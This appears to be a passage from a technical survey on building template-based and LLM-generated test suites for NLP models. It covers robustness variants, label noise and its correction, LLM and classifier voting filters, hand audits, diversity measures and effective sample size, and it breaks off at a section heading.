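The fairness test inserts a personal detail, such as a nationality, religion, occupation or sexual orientation, after the subject of the sentence. The label should stay the same, because a reviewer's religion doesn't affect whether the review is positive. But the insertion makes sense only if the subject is a person, and in film reviews the subject is often the film.

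**Robustness.** Some variants contain spelling changes and other small disturbances. Others come from three published attack methods, which search for a change that makes a model give a different answer. DeepWordBug alters characters, PSO swaps words, and TextBugger does both.

Substituting a word can easily change a sentence's meaning. Xing and colleagues give the example of "This is a delicious food" becoming "This is an acceptable food". The first is clearly praise, but the second is lukewarm, so a model that labels it negative isn't obviously wrong.

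To limit this drift, they score the candidate words with RoBERTa-base and accept a replacement only if its score differs from the original word's by less than 1. They don't define the score. If it is a log-probability, neither word can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as the other. If it is an ordinary probability, the rule excludes practically nothing, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

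Either way, the score measures how well a word fits the gap, and "delicious", "acceptable" and "terrible" can all describe food. A second rule limits how much more specific a replacement word can be, such as "poodle" for "dog", but this wouldn't stop a change from strong to weak praise. Xing and colleagues say only that these settings help to a certain extent, and they don't report how many sentences still drifted. A dictionary that records the strength of a word's sentiment would be a more direct check.

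There is good evidence that drift is common. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, used four methods of changing words, including PSO and CheckList's own changes, to make 8,000 test cases. The tested models appeared to fail 3,262 of them. People examined 500 of these apparent failures and found that:

- 44% were false alarms, because the correct label was no longer the one attached to the case
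- 71% did not preserve the original meaning
- 57% were unnatural
- only 15% were both natural and faithful to the original.

In one case, PSO changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork" but kept the negative label. Another method changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about a phone, although the two words are synonyms only in the legal sense. *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023) reports a similar error in which "to date" became "to appointment".

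The 44% applies to apparent failures. The rate among all 8,000 cases is probably lower, because a wrong label makes a good model appear to fail. Huang and colleagues mistakenly report 1,435 genuine errors, but that is 44% of the 3,262 apparent failures, so it is the number of false alarms. There would be about 1,830 genuine errors.

Their own tool, AEON, gives separate scores for meaning and naturalness. Comparing the embeddings of whole sentences is a poor test of meaning because nearly all the words are the same, so one changed word has little effect. Comparing the changed words alone isn't enough either. In BERT, the embeddings of "accept" and "reject" have a similarity of 0.846, where 1 is the maximum. AEON therefore also compares the short stretch of text around each change, and calculates

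Sim = 0.1 × (lowest local similarity) + 0.2 × (average local similarity) + 0.7 × (whole-sentence similarity)

To measure naturalness, AEON hides each word in turn and uses the probability that BERT gives to the hidden word. This is similar to AutoTestForge's threshold, but Huang and colleagues don't rely on it to detect changes of meaning. Selecting cases with AEON reduced false alarms from 44.0% to 26.2%.

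### What the text-quality check measured

Xing and colleagues also used an automatic classifier to check the quality of their sentiment cases, which were built from Claude 3 Opus templates. The table compares the cases before and after AutoTestForge processed them, with the SST-2 film reviews and CheckList cases for reference.

| Cases | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 7.74% | 86.38% | 5.88% |
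| CheckList | 0.00% | 81.05% | 18.95% |
| Human & AI, before | 6.64% | 91.10% | 2.25% |
| Human & AI, after | 1.04% | 51.62% | 47.34% |
| AI & AI, before | 29.32% | 69.96% | 0.71% |
| AI & AI, after | 8.13% | 59.97% | 31.91% |

The share of low-quality cases rose from 2.25% to 47.34% when people had written the descriptions, and from 0.71% to 31.91% when a model had written everything. Xing and colleagues attribute the drop in quality to the robustness variants, which damage the text on purpose. That is plausible, but they don't give separate figures for each kind of variant, so sentences spoiled by substitution could account for part of the drop.

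These ratings are weak evidence of whether the tests are valid. According to its model card, NVIDIA's *quality classifier deberta*, the classifier was trained on 22,828 samples of web text that people had rated for accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. Its input is meant to be one or more paragraphs. "The food is not poor" is a good test of negation, but it has no depth and isn't useful as web text.

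The classifier also doesn't use the label, so it would give "I didn't regret the flight" the same rating whether the suite labeled the sentence positive or negative. It doesn't check whether a sentence contains the construction the tester wanted, either.

Even on web text, the classifier is poor at recognising high quality, identifying only 117 of 659 high-quality samples. Its overall accuracy was 82.5%, but NVIDIA measured this on part of the training data, where answering "medium" every time would have scored 70%. It is safer to conclude from the table that this classifier rated Claude's sentences more highly than to conclude, as Xing and colleagues do, that LLM-generated cases are generally better than human-designed ones.

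### Slots that have to agree

Filling each slot independently usually works in English because words change form so little, but it can fail. Yang and colleagues' template "No one {pos_verb_present}s the {air_noun}" works because every verb in the pool takes a plain "s", but adding "cherish" would produce "cherishs". CheckList can choose between "a" and "an", but it has no general way to make one slot depend on another.

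In many languages, the words in different slots often have to agree. A French adjective takes the gender of the person it describes, so "Julien est grand" but "Juliette est grande". If the pool contains both forms of the adjective, half the sentences in the Cartesian product are wrong. With a second such adjective, three quarters of them contain an error. A tester could avoid these errors by using only masculine names and adjectives, but would then learn nothing about how the model handles sentences about women.

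Such errors can also change the label. In Russian, a noun's case ending can show whether the noun names the person who acted or the person acted upon, so a wrong ending may change the answer to a question about who did what.

Hlavnova and Ruder (2023), in *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features*, extended CheckList to deal with agreement. Their system, M2C, stores each pool entry with its grammatical features and its different forms. The French template becomes:

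{first_name} est {adj.<first_name.GENDER>}

The program picks a name, looks up its gender and inserts the matching form of the adjective. In general, {X.<Y.D>} means that X must have the same feature as Y on dimension D, such as gender, number or case. The dimensions come from UniMorph, a standard scheme for describing word forms, and testers can add others. In Italian, "il treno", "l'hotel" and "lo studente" are all masculine singular, but the article depends on how the noun begins, so Hlavnova and Ruder added a dimension for this.

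One of their Russian templates shows how many dependencies a simple story can involve. There are three strawberries and five pineapples on a table, Anna eats two strawberries, and the question is how many strawberries are left. The form of each fruit's name depends on the number before it, the form of "two" depends on the fruit's gender, the form of "ate" depends on Anna's gender, and the answer, "one", has to be feminine.

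They tested five language models in 12 languages, with 2,000 cases per template. PaLM 2, the strongest, averaged 98.1% in English and 83.9in Swahili. It scored 0% on one Finnish template involving comparisons, while the generally much weaker mT5-XXL scored 28.7%. All 2,000 cases from that template share one construction, so the zero could come from a single weakness in PaLM 2 or a single mistake in the template or its accepted answers. A tester should read some of the cases before reporting 2,000 failures.

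M2C can get word forms from UnimorphInflect, a program that covers 55 languages. Its accuracy is above 90% in many of them but only 23% in Arabic, so Hlavnova and Ruder listed the forms for their experiments by hand. They did not use a model to help write templates and left that for future work.

Later projects have used machine translation for part of the job, translating the templates rather than asking an LLM to inflect the words in each slot. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes translating 750 templates into Slovak, Czech and Polish with Google Translate and having a native speaker check them. For *EuroGEST* (2025), researchers translated gendered templates into 30 languages the same way. Expert translators rated sample sentences 98.8 out of 100 on average, but their comments led to changes in Catalan, Galician and Italian. In seven languages, the templates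 that used pronouns could not show gender.

LLMs are still unreliable at producing inflected forms in some languages. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023) tested ChatGPT on inflecting invented words and found a bias towards real ones. *YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with more than 600,000 entries, gave LLMs an Arabic word and a list of grammatical features and asked for the matching form. Even strong models had difficulty, particularly with rare forms and with words that have pronouns or prepositions attached. Arabic can express "and they write it" as a single word, for example.

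Rule-based generators are an alternative where they exist. Reda and colleagues used one to produce their reference answers. *LLMs' morphological analyses of complex FST-generated Finnish words* (2024) checked 200 Finnish nouns from another such generator and found six wrong forms. That suggests an error rate of about 3%, although with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. A practical approach is to have an LLM choose the words, a rule-based program inflect them, and a native speaker check every form in the pools before the computer combines them.

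## Finding and correcting wrong labels

A native speaker who approves every form in the pools has checked the grammar of the test cases but not their labels. When the tested model is good, even a few wrong labels can account for most of its apparent failures.

### Four kinds of bad case

Some test cases are malformed. Cho and colleagues ran a test that misspells a word and expects the answer to stay the same. It changed "What is the capital of Chile?" to "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which many people couldn't answer either. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3 sometimes wrote only one sentence for tasks that need two per case. A program can detect a missing sentence, but a person has to judge whether a misspelling is too severe.

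An off-target case has a good sentence and the right label but doesn't test the intended behaviour. For *GPT-HateCheck*, GPT-3.5 had to write harmless sentences that negate a hateful statement. One of its attempts was "Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered." This is harmless but contains no negation, so a model that ignores negation will pass. Off-target cases tend to hide a model's faults in this way, whereas wrong labels mostly cause correct predictions to be counted as failures.

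The same suite files "All heterosexuals should be eradicated from society" under abuse of unprotected groups, such as professions, and labels it non-hateful. This label is wrong because most definitions of hate speech cover attacks based on sexual orientation, so a model that correctly classifies the sentence as hateful fails the test.

In an ambiguous case, more than one answer is correct. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I might answer "son" once and "successor" the next time. Both are true, but an automatic comparison treats the change as a failure. The tester can accept either answer or drop the question.

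Rerunning the tests is a poor way to find bad cases. Cho and colleagues reran each of 99,099 failing tests nine times. Among failures that people had judged to be real faults, 21% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of false alarms caused by a badly altered input. The damage to a question is present in every run, while a model's answers vary, so a failure that recurs every time can be a reason to reread the question.

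The number of bad cases also varies widely between tests. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software used in the same experiments, reports that between 0% and 70% of the failures checked by hand were false alarms, depending on the test and the task. A tester should therefore estimate the error rate for each kind of test, not just for the whole suite.

### What wrong labels do to a failure rate

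The effect is easy to calculate for a task with two labels. Let e be the true failure rate, the share of cases where the model's answer is really wrong, and let n be the label noise, the share of cases whose label is wrong. Assume for now that the model is no more likely to be wrong on mislabelled cases than on the others.

The suite records a failure in two situations. Either the label is right and the model is wrong, which happens in e(1 − n) of the cases, or the label is wrong and the model is right, which happens in (1 − e)n. If both are wrong, they agree, because there are only two labels, and the suite records a pass. So

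observed failure rate = e(1 − n) + (1 − e)n

If a suite of 10,000 cases has 3% label noise and the model is truly wrong on 2% of cases, the suite records 194 real failures and 294 false ones. The observed failure rate is 4.9%, more than twice the true rate, and 60% of the recorded failures are label errors. The other six real failures go unrecorded because the wrong label matches the model's wrong answer.

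The same label noise distorts the observed failure rate of a poor model much less. If the true rate is 30%, the observed rate is 31.2%. Label noise therefore matters most when a tester is comparing good models or looking for the last few faults in one.

Solving the equation for e gives a correction:

e = (observed failure rate − n) / (1 − 2n)

In the example this is (4.88% − 3%) / 0.94 = 2%, the true rate. The correction can go wrong in several ways:

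- **A poor estimate of n.** If the tester puts the noise at 5% when it is really 3%, the corrected failure rate comes out below zero.
- **Very noisy labels.** As n approaches 50%, the divisor approaches zero. At 50% the labels carry no information, and no formula can recover the failure rate.
- **Shared mistakes.** If the tested model and the labeller find the same sentences hard, some labels will be wrong in the model's favour, and the formula will underestimate e.
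- **More than two labels.** The model and the label can then both be wrong and still disagree. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over k labels, the divisor becomes 1 − nk/(k − 1), which is 1 − 1.5n for three labels.

Label noise has also distorted scores on well-known benchmarks. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) had several LLMs relabel existing datasets to flag likely mistakes. LLMs' measured performance was up to 15% higher with accurate labels.

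### Training a classifier to reject bad cases

Yang and colleagues decided separately for each test whether GPT-3's output needed a filter. They had GPT-3 write 30 to 50 cases for each description, and two of the researchers marked every case as valid or invalid. If at least 90% were valid, or 80% for natural language inference, they used GPT-3's output for that test without a filter.

When GPT-3 fell short, they kept generating until they had at least 100 valid and 100 invalid cases. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on these to tell valid cases from invalid ones, and tested it on the original 30 to 50 cases.

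The two annotators agreed on most cases:

| Task | Cases on which they agreed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 438 of 461 (95.0%) | 0.741 |
| Paraphrase | 365 of 401 (91.0%) | 0.812 |
| Inference | 151 of 156 (96.8%) | 0.746 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The inference task has the highest raw agreement but not the highest kappa, because nearly all its cases were valid. Two people who answered "valid" that often without reading the cases would agree about 87% of the time. Agreement was respectable on all the tasks, but the annotators still disagreed on 3% to 9% of cases, which is as large as the label noise a tester might hope to detect.

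The researchers trained 15 classifiers, four for sentiment and 11 for paraphrase. They state that accuracy was consistently above 90%, but their table lists three classifiers at 87.1%, 88.9% and 89.7%. Each figure was also measured on very few cases. A classifier that gets 45 out of 50 right could have a true accuracy from about 79% to 96%.

They also say their classifiers had a success rate of at least 80% on natural language inference, although they trained none for that task. The 80% was the minimum share of valid cases they required from GPT-3. The actual share ranged from 83.4% to 97.5%, so about one in six cases in the worst category was invalid, and nothing removed these cases. Even in sentiment analysis, they did not filter the test for negated positive words, although 9% of its cases were invalid.

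A filter is better judged by the share of invalid cases among those it keeps than by its accuracy. In one sentiment test, about 87 of every 100 cases were valid, and the classifier was right about 94 times in 100. If all six mistakes were valid cases that it rejected, the remaining suite would have no invalid cases. If all six were invalid cases that it kept, 6 of the remaining 93 cases, or 6.5%, would be invalid. Valid cases are easy to replace when a language model writes them, so a tester should set the filter to reject anything doubtful and report the share of invalid cases that remain in the suite.

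Yang and colleagues conclude that their method "guarantees the correctness of the generated cases", but Xing and colleagues later found inconsistent labels in the same data. Xing and colleagues then filtered the data by having models vote on the labels, but don't report how many labels were inconsistent.

### Checking with an entailment model

Training a classifier for each test takes hundreds of human judgements. *GPT-HateCheck* avoided this by using an existing natural language inference model. The researchers wrote one or more statements for each kind of test, used the model to predict whether each message implied them, and combined the predictions with simple rules.

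A sentence such as "Trans rights are not a threat to society" is meant to be harmless because it negates a hateful claim. The program checks it in three steps:

1. It asks the model whether the text contains a negation.
2. It deletes the negation words, which leaves "Trans rights are a threat to society."
3. It asks whether the shortened text contains hate speech against the group, and keeps the original sentence only if both answers are yes.

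This tests the construction as well as the label. Earlier projects used hate speech detectors as filters, including 2022 work by Perez and colleagues on using one language model to provoke harmful replies from another. Filtering a suite that tests detectors with another detector is risky, because the filter will reject the difficult cases that other detectors also get wrong.

The check reduced 5,874 generated messages to 4,731. To see whether this helped, the researchers had three crowd workers rate each of 951 messages, before and after filtering. One expert, a doctoral student, separately judged whether each message was on target.

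| Judgement | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct, according to the crowd | 91.48% | 92.65% |
| On target, according to the crowd | 76.77% | 78.57% |
| On target, according to the expert | 83.28% | 88.57% |

The filter was better at removing off-target cases than wrong labels. It removed about 22% of the rated messages, but the share of wrong labels fell only from 8.5% to 7.4%. It was also wasteful, since the expert judged about 130 of the 207 messages it removed to be on target.

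The crowd workers' ratings of whether cases were on target are unreliable. Agreement among the three workers had a kappa of 0.05, barely above chance, compared with 0.63 for hatefulness. The researchers suspect that paid workers in a hurry didn't study the definitions of the 24 kinds of test. To check whether cases are on target, a tester needs a few people who understand the tests, preferably including more than one expert.

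### AutoTestForge's vote

Xing and colleagues replaced human judgement with five existing classifiers for each task. The system runs every test case through all five and counts how many agree with its label. They use this count twice, with different rules.

The five classifiers vote for the first time after the system has filled the templates and expanded them with RoBERTa. If all five agree with a case's label, the system drops the case as too easy. If three or four agree, it keeps the case. If two or fewer agree, GPT-3.5 rewrites the case and the system adds the new version to the suite.

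The system then produces the variants with substituted words, personal details and typos, and holds a final vote. This time it drops the cases on which all five agree and keeps everything else, including cases whose label all five reject. (A footnote defines a vote the wrong way round, as 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Taken literally, it would have the system drop only the cases that every classifier rejects, which contradicts the researchers' explanation.)

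Suppose 10,000 cases reach a vote, 3% of them have wrong labels, and each of the five classifiers is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five confirm a label is 0.95⁵, or 77%, if the label is correct, and 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million, if it is wrong.

| Classifiers that agree with the label | Correctly labelled cases | Wrongly labelled cases | First vote | Final vote |
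|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,506 | 0 | drop | drop |
| 3 or 4 | 2,183 | 0 | keep | keep |
| 0 to 2 | 11 | 300 | rewrite | keep |

The final vote keeps 2,194 correctly labeled cases and 300 mislabeled ones. That is only 23% of the correctly labeled cases but practically all the mislabeled ones, so label noise rises from 3% to 12%. This inflates the failure rate of any good model tested on the suite.

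The increase depends on how accurate the classifiers are. Xing and colleagues report accuracies of 90.3% to 97.0% for the sentiment classifiers on ordinary test data, and 86.0% to 91.5% for those that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. At these accuracies, 3% noise would rise to about 11% for sentiment and 6.6% for similarity. Template cases are often harder than ordinary text, so the classifiers may do worse on them and confirm fewer correct labels. At 80% accuracy, the noise would still rise, but only to 4.4%.

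The first vote detects wrong labels much better. In the table, the cases it sends for rewriting are almost exactly the ones with wrong labels. GPT-3.5 then rewrites them, but Xing and colleagues don't explain what they ask it to change. If it changes the sentence to fit the label, this removes the label noise. But the system doesn't check the new version until the final vote, which would keep it even if every classifier predicted a different label. The variants with substituted words go through only the final vote, although substitution can turn "delicious" into "acceptable".

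Dropping easy cases saves time and makes the suite more demanding, so it is reasonable once the labels are known to be right. But when classifiers disagree, the case may be hard or its label may be wrong, and both count as hard cases in the final vote. A tester can use the same votes more safely by reading every case that a majority rejects before dropping the easy ones. In the example, the tester would read 311 of the 10,000 cases and find nearly all 300 wrong labels.

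### Voters that make the same mistakes

The calculation assumed that the five classifiers make their mistakes independently. That is unlikely here, because the sentiment classifiers are two versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa and one of a similar model called XLNet, and four of the five were trained on film reviews.

If the five classifiers tend to fail on the same sentences, they will unanimously confirm more of the correct labels, and the system will drop more correct cases. If all five were 95% accurate and always gave the same answer, the system would keep only 5% of the correct cases but 95% of the wrong ones, and label noise would reach 37%. The true figure for classifiers this accurate is probably between 12% and 37%.

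*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly larger models share their mistakes. Nine LLMs from seven families judged 1,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people, from an inference dataset. The models were about 68% accurate on average. If they had voted independently, all nine would have been right on about 3% of the pairs. Instead, they were all right on 29% and all wrong on 5.1%.

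Kohli summarizes this as an effective number of votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine models are worth 2.2 independent votes. Five would be worth about two. A panel that agrees unanimously is also less trustworthy than it seems: on the 319 pairs where all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. These pairs included many on which people disagree, so a panel should do better on short, clear test sentences.

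Choosing more accurate models doesn't necessarily make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent. Adding five small open models to six strong ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

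However, a majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a majority of all 11 models, so more independent votes did not mean a better decision. For a tester, the strong models are better judges of a label, and the weaker ones mainly add disagreement that someone has to resolve. Hossain and colleagues recommend having people label a small set of examples first, using it to measure which mistakes the models share, and only then choosing how to count the votes.

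Voting can remove bad labels even when the voters share mistakes. If the tester keeps every case that a majority confirms, including the easy ones, five identical voters at 95% accuracy would cut label noise from 3% to about 0.2%. But the vote would also remove the correct cases that all the voters get wrong, and these may be the most valuable in the suite. RoBERTa scored 10.17% on sentences in which a speaker retracts a bad opinion. A panel of similar models would reject almost all of these sentences, and the tested model's worst weakness would be missing from the results.

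### Checks from 2025 and 2026

Recent projects often have a model label each case again without showing it the intended answer. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of models that choose among options, used the language model Qwen3.8-27B to write ten inputs for each correct answer. In a second call, Qwen was given only the input and chose an answer, and the researchers discarded the case if this answer differed from the intended one. Gemma, a model from another family, then labelled the test cases too.

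Hiding the intended label matters because a checker that sees it may be biased toward accepting it. However, as *Maya a1* points out, the filter also removes valid hard cases and can't remove mistakes that Qwen makes every time. If Qwen always reads "not uncommon" as "uncommon", it will write the wrong label and then confirm it.

A checker from another model family can catch some of those mistakes. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) used one on 1,065 test cases that had already passed a check by the model that wrote them. The checker agreed with 96.5% of the labels, which leaves about 37 cases for a person to read. The second model may be wrong where the two disagree, and both may be wrong where they agree, so the 3.5% disagreement rate doesn't measure label noise. The researchers warn that none of their results is evidence about human labels.

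In some tests, the expected answer is a setting in a scoring program, such as a minimum word count, rather than a word such as "positive". Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, started from prompts such as "Write a blog post … with at least 400 words", which a program can score by counting. A language model wrote variations, such as one asking for around 450 words, and adjusted the program's settings to match. If the model changed the prompt but not the settings, the program would mark good responses as failures.

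To catch such errors, they gave GPT-5 mini the prompt, the settings and the scoring code. They tested this checker on mistakes that a model had inserted on purpose. It caught 898 of 900 in the set they used to refine its instructions and 2,997 of 3,000 in a new set.

These are excellent results, though deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot than accidental ones. The checker also passed about 90% of the 541 original prompts from IFEval, a widely used benchmark, and many of the prompts it flagged were flawed or ambiguous.

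Sentiment has no scoring code, but a tester can instead give the checker the definition of the behaviour along with the sentence. Inserting known mistakes is also useful for testing the checker. If a tester swaps the labels of 100 correctly labelled cases and the checker finds only 60 of them, it will probably miss many of the natural errors too.

In other projects, people still read every test case. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests whether AI agents obey rules when they use software tools. Claude Sonnet 5 proposed the labels, programs checked the cases, and one person reviewed each label. When a case failed review, the researchers discarded it instead of correcting the label. Discarding is quick and safe, but it makes the suite easier if the model mislabels hard cases more often than easy ones. Correcting the labels keeps the hard cases in the suite, and in a two-label task it takes no more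 work once the reviewer has decided a label is wrong.

### Auditing a sample by hand

A tester who can't read every case should read a random sample of the finished suite, after all filling, expansion and filtering. Thirty cases from each of ten templates are less informative than 300 drawn at random from the whole suite, because one bad word or pattern causes errors throughout a block of cases, and the ten templates may happen to contain most of the errors or none.

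Reviewers should label the sentences without seeing the existing labels. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, one of the researchers checked 420 items this way and disagreed with the automatic label on 42. But 35 of those disagreements came from a single experiment and were parsing errors, in which a program had misread an output. A raw count of disagreements would have greatly overstated the label noise. Someone then has to review the disagreements and decide what caused each one.

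Reviewers also disagree with one another. When five reviewers each labelled 600 *MIRROR* items, all five agreed on only 85.5% of them. If two careful reviewers can't agree on a label, the case is probably ambiguous, and the tester should count it separately from the wrong labels.

Suppose the reviewers find 9 wrong labels in 300 cases. The best estimate of the noise is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5% to 5.6%. This range is too wide to correct the failure rate of a good model. In the earlier example, the observed failure rate was 4.9%. The formula gives a true failure rate of 3.5% if the noise is 1.5%, but a negative number if the noise is 5.6%, so the model might have no faults. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 percentage points would take about 4,500 cases.

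Reading the reported failures is far more efficient. The example suite reports 488 failures, not many more than the 300 cases in the sample, and 294 of the suite's 300 wrong labels are among them. The tester can correct those labels and count the real failures without a formula. The random sample is still necessary, because cases that the model passes can have wrong labels too. The example has only six such cases, but there will be more if the model and the labeller tend to make the same mistakes.

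## Measuring and raising the diversity of the tests

Tests need variety as well as correct labels. A model that ignores negation fails all 60 sentences from "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." for the same reason, so fixing that one fault would clear all 60 failures.

Test cases can differ in at least four ways:

- **Words.** "I didn't love the food" and "I didn't enjoy the flight" differ only in the words that fill the slots.
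- **Sentence structure.** "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." reverses an opinion in a way that no filling of the negation template can.
- **Topic.** A suite may cover only airlines, or toys and mobile apps as well.
- **Behaviour.** Two cases test different behaviours if a model can have the fault that one reveals without having the fault that the other reveals.

Variety of behaviour helps tests find faults, and other kinds of variety help only as far as they lead to it. Structure is usually the best guide to variety of behaviour, as Microsoft's very different results on two kinds of negated sentence suggest. New words help when the fault depends on a particular word, as with "I am a racial minority".

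Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, measured variety of behaviour directly. Their system, BenchMaker, has a language model write multiple-choice questions. They ran a set of models on every question and recorded each question's results as a row of ones (right) and zeros (wrong). The distance between two questions is the share of models that got one right and the other wrong. If four models score 1, 1, 0, 1 on one question and 1, 0, 0, 1 on another, the distance is 0.25. The benchmark's score, which they call knowledge diversity, is the average distance over all pairs of questions.

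A diversity score based on pass/fail results would be a useful check on a template suite, because fillings that always pass or fail together have a distance of zero, no matter how different their words are. Wrong labels distort the distances, so testers should correct the labels before computing the score.

### Measures of wording and structure

The simplest measure of variety in wording is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "I didn't love the food" and "I didn't love the seat" together contain six different words out of ten, a ratio of 0.6. The template's 60 sentences together contain 15 different words out of 340, a ratio of 0.04. The ratio falls as a suite grows, so it is only useful for comparing suites of about the same length.

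Self-BLEU measures how much of each sentence also appears in the others. BLEU scores a translation by counting the runs of one to four words that it shares with reference translations. Self-BLEU treats each sentence as the translation and all the others as references, then averages the scores. A lower average means more variety.

Take the same two sentences. They share four of five single words, three of four pairs, two of three triples and one of two runs of four. BLEU combines these shares as

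(4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2)^(1/4) = 0.67

Both sentences get this score, so Self-BLEU is 0.67. For all 60 sentences it is 0.87, because there are more sentences for each one to match, so comparisons should use the same number of sentences. Yuan and colleagues point out that sample length also biases Self-BLEU and vocabulary size. They instead use the entropy of word frequencies, which is high when a text uses many different words about equally often.

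Yang and colleagues measure structural diversity by counting unique dependency paths. A parser links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, and a path is the sequence of word classes along those links. "I love chicken" has three paths: noun–verb, verb–noun and noun–verb–noun. Replacing "chicken" with "soup" adds no new paths, so this measure misses nearly all the variation that comes from filling a slot.

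### GPT-3 against hand-made templates

Yang and colleagues used both measures to compare the TestAug suites with suites made from existing templates. They drew 100 different sentences for each test, which gave between 1,100 and 1,700 sentences per task.

| Task | Self-BLEU, templates | Self-BLEU, TestAug | Paths, templates | Paths, TestAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.853 | 0.634 | 84 | 480 |
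| Paraphrase | 0.775 | 0.627 | 117 | 418 |
| Inference | 0.454 | 0.430 | 116 | 210 |

The gain for sentiment was large on both measures. For inference, the number of paths rose by 81%, but Self-BLEU hardly changed. The inference templates were more varied to begin with. There were 50 of them, compared with 29 for sentiment and 17 for paraphrase.

The path counts must be totals for each suite, although the paper's text defines them as averages per test case. A sentence of n words has at most n(n − 1)/2 paths, one for each pair of words, so an average of 480 would require sentences of at least 32 words.

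More importantly, the baseline was filled templates, not sentences that people had written freely. Templates repeat wording by design, and for sentiment the template suites score about as high on Self-BLEU as the 60 toy sentences above. Almost any collection of separately written sentences would be more varied. The results show that GPT-3 adds variety to a template suite, but not that it writes more varied tests than people do.

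### How 10,000 cases can be worth 40

Cases from one template tend to pass or fail together, so the number of cases overstates how much evidence a suite provides. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which has the same form as Kohli's effective number of votes:

effective sample size = total cases / (1 + (m − 1)r)

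Here m is the number of cases per template, and r is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same template. If r is 0, every case is independent evidence. If r is 1, all the cases from a template give the same result, so one is enough.

Suppose a suite has 20 templates of 500 cases each and r is 0.5. The effective sample size is 10,000 / 250.5, or about 40. If the observed failure rate is 30%, a tester who treats the cases as independent would report a margin of error of ±0.9 percentage points, when the correct margin is about ±14.

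With ten cases per template instead of 500, the suite would have 200 cases and an effective size of 36, so the other 9,800 add less than the equivalent of four independent cases. Adding fillings cannot raise the effective size above the number of templates divided by r, which is 40 here. Writing 200 templates with ten cases each would give an effective size of 364.

Correlations close to 0.5 occur in real benchmarks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for related questions. On MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in ten languages, allowing for them made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was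 only 1.10.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, has 100 templates with 20 fillings each. Differences between templates account for 93% of the variance in a model's score. This implies a correlation of about 0.4 between fillings of the same template, so the 2,000 cases give about as much information as 230 independent ones. Going from 10 fillings to 20 reduced the standard error by only 3%, while halving it would take about 400 templates.

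Ranking models takes far fewer templates than measuring a failure rate precisely. In the same benchmark, ten randomly chosen templates ranked the models in nearly the same order as all 100 did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. All the models are tested on the same templates, so an unusually hard one lowers every score and affects the ranking less than the scores. Ten might not be enough for models whose scores are closer together.

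Rewording a template can change test results greatly, and adding more names to its slots would not reveal this effect. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) reports that rewording changed measured bias by amounts ranging from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase.

### Reporting results by template

Suppose the suite of 20 templates has an overall failure rate of 25%. The model may fail five templates completely and pass the other 15, or it may fail a quarter of the cases in every template. In the first situation, the tester has five constructions to investigate, and in the second, the slot words are probably the cause. The overall rate is the same in both situations, so a tester should publish the failure rate for each template.

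The overall rate also gives more weight to templates that yield more sentences. A template that yields 864 sentences counts 108 times as much as one that yields eight, even though nobody chose that weighting. Averaging the template rates with equal weight or drawing the same number of cases from each template avoids this.

The simplest margin of error treats each template's rate as one data point. With 20 templates, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 20 rates divided by √20. If five rates are 100% and the other 15 are zero, the standard error is 10 percentage points. Miller gives a more general formula for groups of unequal size, and recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions. For a template suite, this would be "10,000 cases from 20 templates".

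These margins are based on the assumption that the templates are a sample of all the templates the tester might have written, which is right for a claim about negation in general. A claim about these 20 patterns alone would have a much smaller margin, but few readers would care about that claim.

When there are few templates, the usual formulas give intervals that are too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated groups of questions, and only the intervals from a Bayesian model that represented the groups contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent trials as if it were a real count. The effective sample size is useful for planning a suite, but the published interval should come from a model of the grouped data.

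To compare two models, a tester should take the difference between them on each template and then average the differences. If the two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the comparison. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at one third, but the numbers in it give one half.)

### Why generators repeat themselves

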